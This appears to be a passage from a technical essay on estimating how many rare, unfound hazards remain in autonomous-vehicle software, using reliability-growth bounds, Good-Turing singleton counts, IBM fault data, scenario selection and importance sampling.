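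Large software systems may have lighter tails than the worst row of the table. Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, discuss Adams's measurements of bugs in IBM's software. Among the more frequent bugs, the density of bugs at rate L varied roughly as L^(−1.5), which corresponds to an a of 0.5. Among the rarer ones it varied as L^(−1), the limit in which a is zero and the failure rate falls as 1/m. Nobody has shown that road hazards follow this favorable pattern. Adams's data also left out the bugs that no customer had yet encountered, which matter most here. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from large systems in which about a third of the known faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A developer therefore has to measure a from the fleet's own test record.

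### An upper limit on what remains

The power law requires an assumption about the tail. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield found a limit that requires knowing only the number of hazards, N, not their rates.

Consider a single term, L e^(−Lm), after a fixed number of miles. If L is large, the fleet has almost certainly found the hazard already. If L is small, the hazard probably survives but adds little. The worst hazard lies in between. The derivative of the term with respect to L is (1 − Lm) e^(−Lm), which is zero at L = 1/m, where the term equals 1/(em), with e ≈ 2.718. No hazard can contribute more than that on average, so N hazards together satisfy

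R(m) ≤ N/(em)

In the few-hazards case, where N = 100, the expected rate after a billion test miles is at most one surprise per 27 million miles. This limit is far higher than the true rate but 27 times lower than the starting rate, and a developer could claim it without having measured the rate of any hazard. In the many-hazards case, where N = 100,000, the limit after a billion miles is one surprise per 27,000 miles, which is 37 times higher than the starting rate. It does not drop below the starting rate until the fleet has driven 37 billion miles.

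The formula is not especially loose when there are many hazards. Reaching one surprise per 10 million miles takes 230 billion miles of testing under the model and 368 billion under the limit. Neither distance is feasible, because the number of hazards, N, is so large. Bishop and Bloomfield note that in the extreme case of infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction do not change the failure rate.

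They calculate that the limit is too pessimistic by a factor of about 4 if the hazards' rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five orders of magnitude. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield obtain a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the logarithms of the rates follow a bell curve, as earlier research had suggested for software. Under that assumption, faults eventually become scarce as their rate falls, whereas under a power law they keep becoming more numerous. Test records from the first few million miles may fit both distributions.

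For anyone testing cars, the harder problem is estimating N, the total number of hazards. A software engineer can estimate the number of faults from the size of the program, and Bishop and Bloomfield used one and a half times the number of known faults in several of their examples. Nobody has a comparable rule for the number of situations in a city that a car might mishandle. Multiplying the known hazards by 1.5 would badly underestimate the total in the many-hazards case, where a billion miles reveal only 995 of 100,000 hazards.

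### Repairs that fail

The calculation so far assumes that every repair works the first time. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability q, and that the engineers try again whenever the hazard recurs. They then remove hazard i at a rate of qL_i per mile instead of L_i, and the remaining rate becomes Σ L_i e^(−qL_i m). This is the original formula with qm miles in place of m. Brady and colleagues mention a correction factor of 0.85 from earlier work. Using it as q would raise the required mileage by about 18%. If half of all repairs fail, the required mileage doubles. Bishop and Bloomfield reach a similar result for faults that must cause d failures before anyone corrects them, where the limit rises to Nd/(em).

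Failed repairs therefore lengthen the search by a constant factor but don't change the exponent. They also make the slope of the discovery curve understate the risk, because a hazard that has been found but not fixed no longer adds to the slope but can still hurt someone.

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how much d can matter even for a common hazard. MPR News (2025) reported that federal regulators opened an investigation in October 2025, after an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus, and that Waymo then planned a software recall. The company updated 3,000 vehicles in December, but a school district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that bus cameras in Austin kept recording violations. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one trained network handles most of the processing between the sensors and the steering,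 makes unwanted behavior hard to remove because engineers must guess which training data will change it.

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) also argues that the number of examples a learned driver needs increases by more than a constant factor. It considers a network that learns to drive by imitating recorded examples. In ordinary traffic, several actions are often correct but the recording contains only one, so common examples push the network in random directions. Over m examples, this noise grows in proportion to √m, like a random walk. A rare case that makes up a share p of the examples pushes consistently in one direction, so its effect grows as pm. The network learns the case only when pm exceeds √m, apart from a constant, so m must reach about 1/p² rather than 1/p.

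Under a power-law tail, this replaces m with √m, which halves the exponent and squares every factor in the table. A tenfold cut in risk then takes about 316 times the data if a is 0.2, 10,000 times if a is 0.5 and 10 billion times if a is 0.8.

The proof concerns a very small network and comes from researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems that promotes its own way around the problem. It also assumes a developer who only adds more recorded driving. Engineers who meet a strange scene once can stage or simulate it hundreds of times and train on the results, which raises p. I expect most serious developers to do this, and the squared factors are best read as the consequence of not doing it.

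### Repairs that add new hazards

A repair may also introduce a new hazard. In the many-hazards case, each successful repair removes one surprise per 100 billion miles, so a repair that adds one surprise per 100 million miles cancels out a thousand successful ones.

Bishop and Bloomfield are not very concerned about this, because testing also finds the new hazards. A hazard introduced at mile c contributes at most 1/(e(m − c)), which is close to the old limit once the fleet has driven far beyond c. They compared their limit with data from an experiment on three versions of a program that contained 31 distinct faults. Most times to failure were longer than the limit predicted. One was far shorter because of a faulty correction, but this had little effect on later growth in reliability.

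That reassurance depends on a long period of testing after the repair. If a developer releases the car soon after repairing the last known hazard, m − c is close to zero, and there is effectively no limit on the new hazard. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the software for a long time without seeing a failure from it seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports Littlewood and Wright's result that restarting a demonstration test after a repair, and ignoring earlier results, is less conservative than counting the failure and assuming that the repair changed nothing. With a heavy tail, that assumption is also nearly true.

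### Hazards that differ in severity

The model counts a scraped bumper and a death as one surprise each. To calculate harm instead, multiply each term by the average harm s_i that hazard i causes when the car meets it:

H(m) = Σ s_i L_i e^(−L_i m)

The exponential is unchanged, because the fleet finds a hazard at the same speed whether it is mild or deadly. If severity is unrelated to frequency, harm falls as m^(−(1−a)), like the surprise rate. If rarer hazards tend to be worse, harm falls more slowly. When severity scales as L^(−b), harm falls as m^(−(1−a−b)), provided a + b is below 1, so a tail with a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 behaves like the bottom row of the table. If rarer hazards are milder, b is negative and harm falls faster than the surprise rate.

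Brady and colleagues point out that one can instead apply the equations to a single class of bugs, such as those that could kill, as long as the class is consistently defined and contains enough bugs. This gives severe hazards their own discovery curve. The curve will have few data points, and developers are often tempted to add more common events, usually disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that found falling disengagement rates for some manufacturers, but warns against pooling disengagements with collisions without an explicit model of severity.

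### A road that changes

The last assumption is that each hazard occurs at the same rate in service as in testing. If hazard i has rate L_i during testing but K_i in service, the total rate of unfound hazards in service is Σ K_i e^(−L_i m). A hazard that never occurs on the test routes has L_i = 0, so no amount of testing on those routes will find it, even though its K_i may be large. Bishop and Povyakalo show in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* how to recalculate a confidence bound when actual use differs from the test in this way.

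Bishop and Bloomfield examined the failure record of the Tropico-R telephone exchange, whose makers kept installing it at new sites. The time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum, but it dropped after long use, apparently because new sites used the software in ways that triggered dormant faults. Failures are likely to become more frequent in the same way when a driverless fleet enters a new city.

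Clustering also slows the discovery of hazards such as Halloween costumes and blizzards. If encounters with a hazard come in batches of ten, each on a single day, the fleet has a tenth as many separate chances to discover it. The chance of missing it is then e^(−Lm/10), the same as if the fleet had driven a tenth of the miles.

New hazards also appear, such as an unfamiliar vehicle or a new design of road sign. If B new hazards appear per mile of fleet driving and each persists until the fleet finds it, the number of unfound hazards changes by B − R per mile. That number levels off only when R equals B, so in the long run the fleet meets surprises at the same rate as new hazards appear. With ten new hazards a year and a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, that means one surprise per 10 million miles, even if engineers had fixed every original hazard. A fleet ten times larger would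 meet one per 100 million miles, because it would find each new hazard sooner. The risk can take a very long time to reach this level. If each new hazard occurs only once per 100 billion miles, the smaller fleet would need a thousand years to drive that far, and ten more such hazards a year would barely change its present risk.

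## Estimating from test records how much remains unfound

A developer cannot calculate the unfound rate directly, because the formula contains the frequency of every hazard, including those nobody has met. But the developer can estimate the rate from the fleet's test record. The most important figure in that record is the number of singletons, the hazards that the fleet has met exactly once.

### The Good-Turing estimate

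If the fleet has driven m miles and its record contains f₁ singletons, the estimated rate at which it will meet new hazards is

R ≈ f₁ / m

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists now use it to estimate how many genetic variants they have yet to see.

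Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles and has 66 dangerous events, which engineers trace to 40 different hazards. The fleet met 25 of these hazards once, 8 twice, 4 three times, 2 four times and 1 five times. The 25 hazards met only once give an estimated rate of 25 encounters with unfound hazards per 10 million miles, or one per 400,000 miles. If the fleet had met only 2 of the 40 hazards once, the estimate would be one per 5 million miles. Both records contain 40 known hazards, but the estimated risk from unfound hazards is 12.5 times higher in the first.

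This works because an event removed at random from the record can stand in for the next event on the road. If we remove one of the 66 events, its hazard is missing from the other 65 only if the event was a singleton, which has a probability of 25/66, or 38%. About 38% of coming events should therefore involve a new hazard. The fleet has an event every 152,000 miles, so it should encounter a new hazard about once every 400,000 miles.

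A hazard with rate L has a probability of Lm e^(−Lm) of turning up exactly once in m miles. Its expected contribution to the unfound rate is L e^(−Lm), the same expression divided by m. Summed over all hazards, the expected number of singletons is therefore m times the expected unfound rate. This holds for any number of hazards with any mixture of rates, so the estimate needs no assumption about the tail. It does assume that the fleet meets hazards independently and at constant rates, and that a hazard can recur after its first appearance.

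Statisticians usually count observations instead of miles and estimate what share of future observations will be of a new kind. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that this estimate is off by at most 1/n on average after n observations, or 1.5 percentage points for 66 events.

### Telling Koopman's two cases apart

Koopman's two vehicles both start with one surprise per million miles. The table gives the expected results if engineers log every surprise but leave the hazards in place.

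| Test miles | Few-hazards case: singletons | Miles per new hazard | Many-hazards case: singletons | Miles per new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9 of 10 events | 1.1 million | 10 of 10 events | 1.0 million |
| 100 million | 37 of 100 events | 2.7 million | 100 of 100 events | 1.0 million |
| 1 billion | 0 of 1,000 events | 22 billion | 990 of 1,000 events | 1.01 million |

After 10 million miles, nearly every event is new in both cases, so the records look alike. By 100 million miles the records are clearly different, even though the fleet is still far from finding every hazard in the easier case.

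The difference comes from repeats, as in the puzzle about how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. With 100 equally frequent hazards, a repeat becomes more likely than not by the 13th surprise. With 100,000 hazards, that takes about 373 surprises. A developer who logs 100 surprises without a repeat can conclude with 95% confidence that there are at least about 1,650 hazards. Unequal frequencies make repeats more likely, so if the frequencies differ, the minimum is higher.

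### How large the error can be

Hazards can remain unfound even when a record has no singletons, but the 95% upper bound on the expected unfound rate is then about 3/m, the same rate that the test-distance formula gives for a drive without any event. Each hazard becomes a singleton with probability p = Lm e^(−Lm), so the chance that none does is the product of all the (1 − p) terms. That product is at most e^(−Σp), and Σp equals m times the expected unfound rate. If the expected unfound rate were 3/m or higher, a record without singletons would have at most an e^(−3), or about 5%, chance of occurring.

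A fleet therefore needs 300 million miles and no singletons to show that new hazards appear less than once per 100 million miles. In the few-hazards case, the true rate of new hazards after a billion miles is one per 22 billion miles, but the record supports only a claim of one per 333 million. Unlike the clean-drive test, the estimate allows repeated encounters with known hazards, but every hazard on the list, including the one found last, must have appeared at least twice.

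The bound applies to the average over all the records such a test might produce, and the result of any one test can be worse. For example, if the fleet should encounter a hazard three times on average, there is a 5% chance that it never encounters it.

Small counts also leave a wide relative margin of error. With 2 singletons in 10 million miles, the estimated rate is one new hazard per 5 million miles, but the 95% upper bound on that rate is one per 1.6 million. With 25 singletons over the same distance, the estimate is one per 400,000 miles and the upper bound is one per 287,000.

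Better statistical methods cannot narrow the margin of error much. Rajaraman and colleagues calculate that the Good-Turing estimate has a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.61/n. After 1,000 events, this corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points in the share of new events. They also prove that no estimator can reduce the worst case below 0.25/n, which corresponds to 1.6 points after the same number of events. Errors of this size hardly matter when 99% of events are new, but they are far too large to distinguish a share of one in a thousand from one in a million.

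Favaro and Naulet prove a stronger result about relative error. For any estimator and any percentage below 100, there is a set of frequencies for which the estimate is off by more than that percentage almost every time. To restore a guarantee, they need a strict condition on how closely the tail follows a power law, because assuming that it roughly follows one is not enough.

They also give a confidence interval that requires no assumption about the tail, though they call its constants slightly too pessimistic. For Koopman's cases after a billion miles, the interval puts the share of new events at 58% or more with many hazards and 26% or less with few, so even this crude interval separates the two cases. A developer can therefore learn from test records that much remains unfound well before the same records could show that almost nothing does.

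Frequent software changes make the margin worse. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. A fleet that drives 100 million miles a year covers about 1.9 million miles between weekly updates. If only miles on the current version counted, a week without any singletons would show only that the fleet meets new hazards at a rate of at most one per 640,000 miles.

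### How many hazards remain, and how rare they are

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on the remaining risk requires the total number of hazards, and the same test record gives an estimated minimum for that total. Under a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984, at least f₁²/(2f₂) hazards should remain unmet, where f₁ is the number met exactly once and f₂ the number met exactly twice. In the example this is 25²/16, or about 39, so the 40 known hazards are at most about half of the total.

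In the many-hazards case, a billion miles should produce about 990 hazards seen once and 5 seen twice. The formula then estimates 99,000 unmet hazards, which is almost exactly right. But the number seen twice could easily be 2 or 9 by chance, which would change the estimate to 245,000 or 54,000. When hazards differ in frequency, the formula gives only a minimum. A minimum is unsuitable for Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, which is safe only if the developer does not underestimate the total.

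Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, doubt that engineers can trust estimates of the number of faults left in a program. They add that even a correct number would not give the failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. The singleton estimate avoids this problem by measuring the combined failure rate directly.

A developer who believes that the tail follows a power law can also estimate its exponent, a, by dividing the number of singletons by the number of known hazards. In the example, 25/40 gives 0.625, and a tenfold cut in risk would take about 460 times the miles already driven. If only 2 of the 40 hazards were singletons, the exponent would be 0.05 and the factor about 11. But any tail looks heavy at first, because every new record starts with only singletons. In the few-hazards case, the ratio is 0.95 after 10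 million miles, 0.58 after 100 million and nearly zero after a billion. Under a true power law the ratio would stay the same, so a developer should compute it at several points in the test.

The full set of counts can also be used to forecast how many new hazards the fleet will find if it drives the same distance again. The expected number is f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄ and so on, which in the example is 25 − 8 + 4 − 2 + 1, or 20. The forecast becomes erratic when the extra distance is longer than the original test. The developer can check the method by making the forecast from the first half of the record and comparing it with what the fleet found in the second half.

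### What can spoil the record

The estimate depends on what engineers count as the same hazard. If they treat each of the 66 events as unique, all of them are singletons, and the estimate rises to one new hazard per 152,000 miles. If they file them all under "perception error", there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. No level of detail is naturally the right one. Abrecht and colleagues, writing about neural networks for driving, note that one can keep adding lighting, weather, colour and texture to a scene description until the combinations are practically infinite.

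If hazards are defined by their causes, engineers can test whether two events belong to the same hazard. After repairing the cause of one event, they can replay the other logged events through the new software and count any that the repair also fixes as the same hazard. The estimate may be unreliable if it changes greatly when a second team classifies the same events independently. The classification rules should be written before the test begins, since a developer can always lower the estimate by using broader classes.

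Repairs can make the estimate far too high, because a hazard that engineers fix after its first appearance cannot recur and so stays a singleton. If they repaired every hazard immediately in the few-hazards case, the record after a billion miles would contain 100 singletons. The estimate would then be one new hazard per 10 million miles, although the true figure is one per 22 billion. Engineers can recognize this error when new hazards are becoming scarcer but the record has hardly any repeats. One remedy is to keep running the unrepaired software on the fleet's sensor data, without letting it steer, so that the log still records when an old hazard would have recurred.

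Another remedy is to use the dates of discovery. CSIAC (2013), a US Defense Department information centre, lists the inputs for reliability models of this kind, including the first occurrence of each failure mode and the expected effectiveness of each fix. In the simplest version, which assumes a power law, the exponent is the number of hazards found divided by the sum of ln(m/t), where t is the mileage at which the fleet found each one. The current rate of new hazards is the exponent times the number found, divided by m. If ln(m/t) averages 1.6 over the 40 hazards, the exponent is 0.625 and the rate is again one per 400,000 miles. Unlike the singleton estimate, this method requires an assumption about the tail.

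The third weakness is the choice of routes. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) writes that engineers cannot currently test a program in one environment and use reliability models to predict its behaviour in another. The singleton estimate likewise applies only to the mix of roads and weather in the test, but a developer who knows the mix in service can correct for the difference. Suppose heavy rain made up 1% of the 10 million test miles but will make up 10% of service miles, and the fleet met 5 of its 25 singletons in heavy rain. The estimate is then one new hazard per 20,000 miles in heavy rain and one per 495,000 miles otherwise. Weighted by the service mix, the overall estimate is one per 147,000 miles, nearly three times the rate in the test.

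This correction fails for conditions the fleet never drove in, because they have no record to weight. It also requires the mileage in each condition, not just the number of hazards found there. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe two releases of a commercial system in which almost all the faults found before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use. They suggest that the modules with few early faults may not have been tested properly, but they had no data on testing effort to check this. Likewise, a fleet may have found few hazards in a district because it has seldom driven there.

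Clustered events make the estimate too low. If ten cars meet the same unfamiliar hazard in one blizzard, the log records it ten times, so it isn't a singleton, although the fleet has had only one chance to discover it. Suppose 10 of the 15 repeated hazards in the example each occurred on a single day. Counting each of those 10 hazards once raises the number of singletons from 25 to 35 and the estimate to one new hazard per 286,000 miles. Clusters are easy to spot if the log contains dates and places.

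Dangerous events that nobody notices are the hardest to correct for. If the log misses half of all events at random, the developer must double the estimate. To measure the share it misses, the developer needs an independent source, such as complaints from the public or the school bus cameras that recorded Waymo's violations in Austin. If outsiders report 30 dangerous events and the fleet's log contains 20 of them, the log captures about two-thirds. But some hazards may be missing from the log for the same reason they are dangerous. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may pass within inches and log the mile as uneventful. To find out how often this happens, the developer has to review a random sample of such miles, preferably with sensors or software that the car does not use to drive.

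### Blind-spot mass

Engineers may need several examples of a hazard before they can retrain a network or check that a repair works. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the Good-Turing approach to this problem in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They divide the conditions in which a machine-learning system operates into states and choose a threshold τ. Blind-spot mass is the probability that the system is in a state with fewer than τ examples in the data. When τ is 1, this is the ordinary Good-Turing quantity.

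By the same algebra as before, the combined rate of hazards that the fleet has met exactly k times is approximately (k + 1)f₍ₖ₊₁₎/m. In the example, hazards met fewer than twice have an estimated combined rate of (25 + 2 × 8)/10 million, or one per 244,000 miles. For hazards met fewer than three times, the rate is one per 189,000 miles. If engineers need three examples of a hazard to repair it reliably, this last rate describes the remaining risk better than the rate for unfound hazards alone, which is one per 400,000 miles.

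Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each state by the harm an error there would cause. Their data come from wearable motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions, not from driving. With a threshold of five, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% for both datasets and conclude that large blind spots are a general property of deployed machine learning.

The numbers do not support such a broad conclusion. The paper calculates them by using each state's share of the sample as its probability. A state that does not appear in the sample therefore has a probability of zero, so the calculation leaves out the states that Good and Turing set out to measure. It counts only the share of the sample that belongs to states with one to four examples. In the hospital data, a state is the first four characters of an admission's main diagnosis code. With so many possible codes and only 275 admissions,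 it is unsurprising that about 261 admissions had a code that appeared fewer than five times.

The agreement between the two datasets also depends on how finely the paper divides the states. The comparison used finer bins of tilt and intensity for the motion data than the main analysis did. In a public dataset of 14 activities, adding tilt and intensity to the state definitions increased the number of states from 14 to 78 and raised the blind-spot mass, even though the data stayed the same.

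A state with few examples is also not necessarily a hazard. The paper splits a system's accuracy into its accuracy in well-supported states and its accuracy in states with few examples. This split is valid for any system, but it implies a limit on overall accuracy only if the system does badly in the states with few examples. A driving system that generalises well may handle most of them, as it would a new stop sign that resembles the old one.

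### Evidence on whether the tail is heavy

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown ones might be economically infeasible. Determining whether they do requires a record of how often each separate hazard occurs. The best such records come from ordinary software.

Edward Adams of IBM analysed design errors that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). He sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by how often each fault would cause a problem. Littlewood reprints the results, and the table gives them for the first product, with the share of failures calculated from the frequencies.

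| Average running time before one such fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults are "5,000-year bugs". Together with the 1,600-year class, they make up 63% of the faults but cause only 2.4% of the failures. The two most frequent classes contain fewer than 2% of the faults but cause almost two-thirds of the failures. In the other products, the two rarest classes cause between 2% and 5% of failures.

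By the arithmetic above, the 5,000-year class contains a third of the faults but causes less than 1% of failures. It is easy to confuse these two shares, as Ladkin seems to do in concluding from this class that testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of a program's failures. Fenton and Neil describe Adams's finding correctly when they write that a small proportion of the latent faults causes most failures in operation.

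A car driven continuously at 25 miles per hour would cover 1.1 billion miles in 5,000 years. If its hazards had the same distribution as the faults in Adams's first product, eliminating all but the two rarest classes would cut the failure rate by a factor of about 40. That result is much closer to Koopman's few-hazards case than to his many-hazards case, even though the list of rare faults is long.

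Adams's data leave out faults that no customer had met, but such faults would have to be extremely numerous to matter. Faults in each class of the table cause failures about a third as often as those in the next more frequent class, so the number of faults would have to triple from class to class for the rarer ones to contribute equally. Between the two rarest classes, the number grows by only a fifth. If every missing class had as many faults as the 5,000-year class, together they would add about 0.3% to the failure rate.

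A more serious doubt is that roads may not resemble the work IBM's customers gave their computers. Adams counted mistakes in code that people had written to a specification. A driving network's weaknesses depend on gaps in its training, and ordinary things can combine on the road in far more ways than a business user combines commands. Adams's figures show that the frequencies of faults within a real system can differ more than 3,000-fold, so neither of Koopman's cases, which have equally frequent hazards, is realistic. But the figures cannot establish how the frequencies of rare hazards are distributed for a car.

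Other software records are less informative. Littlewood reports diminishing returns from debugging in every dataset that the Centre for Software Reliability in London had analysed. Diminishing returns occur whenever some faults are more frequent than others, so they are compatible with either a heavy or a light tail. In one system, engineers had corrected faults after several hundred failures, and the failure rate was still about one per hundred hours. Littlewood could not tell whether the rate would eventually approach zero or level off.

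Researchers can count how many new types of traffic scenario appear with each additional kilometre of recorded driving. If new types become rare, the recordings contain most of the types in that area. The result depends heavily on how scenarios are classified. New types will soon become rare if the categories are as broad as "car cuts in ahead", but may never do so if the categories also include the weather, the vehicle's colour and its load. The count doesn't measure hazards, because the vehicle may handle a thousand new scenarios correctly and fail in a familiar one. Researchers can use it to check whether a set of test scenarios covers the types that its designers chose to distinguish.

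Disengagement records are closer to what is needed, because each entry concerns the system's own driving and not just an unusual scene. However, many disengagements are precautionary, and a short description such as "planning discrepancy" may cover dozens of causes. The falling rates that some manufacturers have reported show that common problems are becoming less frequent. Drawing any conclusion about rare problems would require records that identify the cause of each event and show how many causes had occurred only once.

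In 2025 Waymo released the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which contains 4,021 segments, about 12 hours of driving, showing kinds of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that figure refers to segments, such situations appear in fewer than one in about 3,300, or less than once every 250 miles or so at 25 miles per hour. They are difficult to collect for training, but may still be hundreds of thousands of times more frequent than a hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles. The dataset shows that unusual scenes vary widely, and developers can use it to compare how their systems handle them. They cannot use it to estimate how much risk rare situations pose, because Waymo chose the segments for their rarity and a scene's inclusion does not mean that any vehicle failed there.

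Developers can best settle the question because they have both the event logs and the mileage. A useful disclosure would need only the miles driven on each software version, the number of hazards encountered once, twice and three times, and the rules for deciding when two events had the same cause. A hundred events classified by cause would be enough for an outsider to distinguish a vehicle like the one in Koopman's few-hazards case from one whose hazards almost never recur.

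## Choosing where to search: road miles, selected scenarios or simulation

If a test record suggests a heavy tail, waiting for the remaining hazards to appear on ordinary roads will take too long. Developers can instead search where hazards should be more common, using chosen routes, selected scenarios or simulated traffic that deliberately behaves badly, or they can look for hazards through analysis on paper. They can compare the first three methods by their multiplier, which is how many times more likely a mile of the search is to meet a given hazard than an ordinary mile.

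If the search has multiplier M_i for hazard i, the unfound rate in the discovery-and-repair model becomes

R(m) = Σ L_i e^(−M_i L_i m)

In Koopman's many-hazards case, cutting the rate of surprises tenfold takes 230 billion miles of ordinary driving. A search with a multiplier of 1,000 for every hazard would need 230 million miles, and one with a multiplier of 100,000 would need 2.3 million. But the same search can have very different multipliers for different hazards. If the multiplier is zero for hazards that make up a fifth of the risk, that fifth remains however long the search runs, so a tenfold cut is impossible. Ordinary driving is slower, but its multiplier is 1 for every hazard on the roads the car will use.

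### When selected scenarios beat random ones

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues compare random and selected tests in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, using a model from software engineering. They count driving in scenarios instead of miles. Let q be the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from ordinary driving. In the simplest version, all failures have one cause, and engineers repair it completely as soon as a test reveals it. The chance that t random scenarios all miss it is (1 − q)^t, so the expected failure probability after testing is

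q(1 − q)^t

Now suppose the testers sort scenarios into n kinds, such as cut-ins and left turns across traffic, and run t_i tests of kind i. The detection rate d_i is the probability that one test of kind i reveals the failure. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − d₁)^(t₁) × (1 − d₂)^(t₂) × … × (1 − d_n)^(t_n)

If every kind has the same detection rate d, this simplifies to q(1 − d)^t, and selection is better only if d is greater than q. If the detection rates differ but are all small, selection is better only if their average over all the tests is greater than q.

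This condition can fail even when testers choose scenarios that look difficult. Suppose q is 1 in 100,000 and testers spread 10,000 tests evenly over 100 kinds of scenario. The failure occurs in only one kind, and the tests of that kind resemble ordinary driving in such scenarios.

| Where the failure occurs | Multiplier of selection | Risk left after random tests | Risk left after selected tests |
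|---|---|---|---|
| A kind that makes up 0.1% of driving | 10 | 90% | 37% |
| A kind that makes up 1% of driving | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| A kind that makes up 20% of driving | 0.05 | 90% | 99.5% |
| A kind missing from the list | 0 | 90% | 100% |

In the top row, the car fails in one in 100 scenarios of the dangerous kind, so 100 tests of that kind leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the risk. In the third row, it fails in only one in 20,000. Random testing would include about 2,000 scenarios of the dangerous kind, while the even split includes only 100, and the failure cannot occur in its other 9,900 tests. Selection removes more risk than random testing when the dangerous kind makes up a larger share of the tests than of ordinary driving.

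Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. They also warn that selected scenarios may mostly reveal very rare faults, like Adams's 5,000-year bugs. Engineers can't judge what a repair is worth without knowing how often the hazard occurs in ordinary driving, which a staged scenario does not show.

### Choosing routes and sifting recordings

The same arithmetic applies to road miles. If heavy rain makes up 1% of ordinary driving and the test fleet drives only in heavy rain, the multiplier is 100 for hazards that occur only in heavy rain and zero for hazards that occur only in dry weather. A developer with a large archive of recorded drives can also pick out the risky passages and replay them through new software. If a filter keeps a share s of the archive and a fraction c of all encounters with a hazard, the multiplier is c/s. For example, a filter that keeps 1% of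 the recordings and 30% of the encounters has a multiplier of 30.

*Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites 11 kinds of rare scenario that Waymo selected, including flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control. These made up 0.03% of 6.4 million miles of driving logs, or roughly 1,900 miles. Replaying only those miles would have a multiplier of at most about 3,300, and only for hazards that never occur outside them.

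Xiong and colleagues trained a network to rank recorded passages of driving by risk. Given one hazardous and one ordinary passage from their test data, it ranks the hazardous one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its inputs are a map and the road users' positions, speeds and headings. It has no information about clothing, so it cannot pick out a child in a yellow raincoat unless the child also moves dangerously.

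### Importance sampling

Selecting scenarios distorts the crash rate, because a car that crashes in half of its selected tests will not crash on half of its trips. Importance sampling removes this distortion. The tester makes certain events more common in simulation, then gives each resulting crash proportionately less weight.

Suppose that in ordinary traffic a pedestrian steps into the road in one simulated run in 1,000, and that the car hits one such pedestrian in 100. The true crash probability is then 1 in 100,000 per run. Ten thousand runs of ordinary traffic would contain about ten of these pedestrians and probably no crash. The tester therefore makes a pedestrian step out in half of the runs, which produces about 5,000 pedestrians and 50 crashes. Because pedestrians now step out 500 times as often as in ordinary traffic, each crash counts as 1/500. The weighted total is 0.1 crashes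 in 10,000 runs, which matches the true probability of 1 in 100,000. With 50 crashes, the typical error is about 14%. Simulating ordinary traffic would take 5 million runs to reach the same error.

In general, a run x has the weight P(x)/Q(x), where P is its probability in ordinary traffic and Q is its probability in the altered traffic. To estimate the crash probability, engineers add up the weights of the runs that crashed and divide by the total number of runs. They can also use the weights to estimate how often each kind of failure would occur on the road, so they can repair the most common ones first.

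The method can give a wrong estimate without any sign of error. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a ladder falls off a truck, which happens in one ordinary run in 200,000, and the altered traffic inadvertently makes this fifty times rarer. Ten thousand runs will almost certainly contain no falling ladder, so the estimate will stay at 1 in 100,000, although the true crash rate is now about 1 in 67,000. The method would still be right on average over a great many repetitions, because the occasional ladder crash would count fifty times, but that doesn't help a developer who runs the test once.

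O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), simulated two kilometres of a Californian motorway with the tested car and five others, whose driving they modelled on recordings of real traffic. Their software ran a batch of simulations, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in the most dangerous runs, and repeated the process. The other cars ended up boxing in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, a modest gain. The search had to adjust about 500 variables, and with so many, the weights that correct for the shift become numerically unstable. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, reports that practitioners already use related methods but still name the large number of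 variables as a key limitation.

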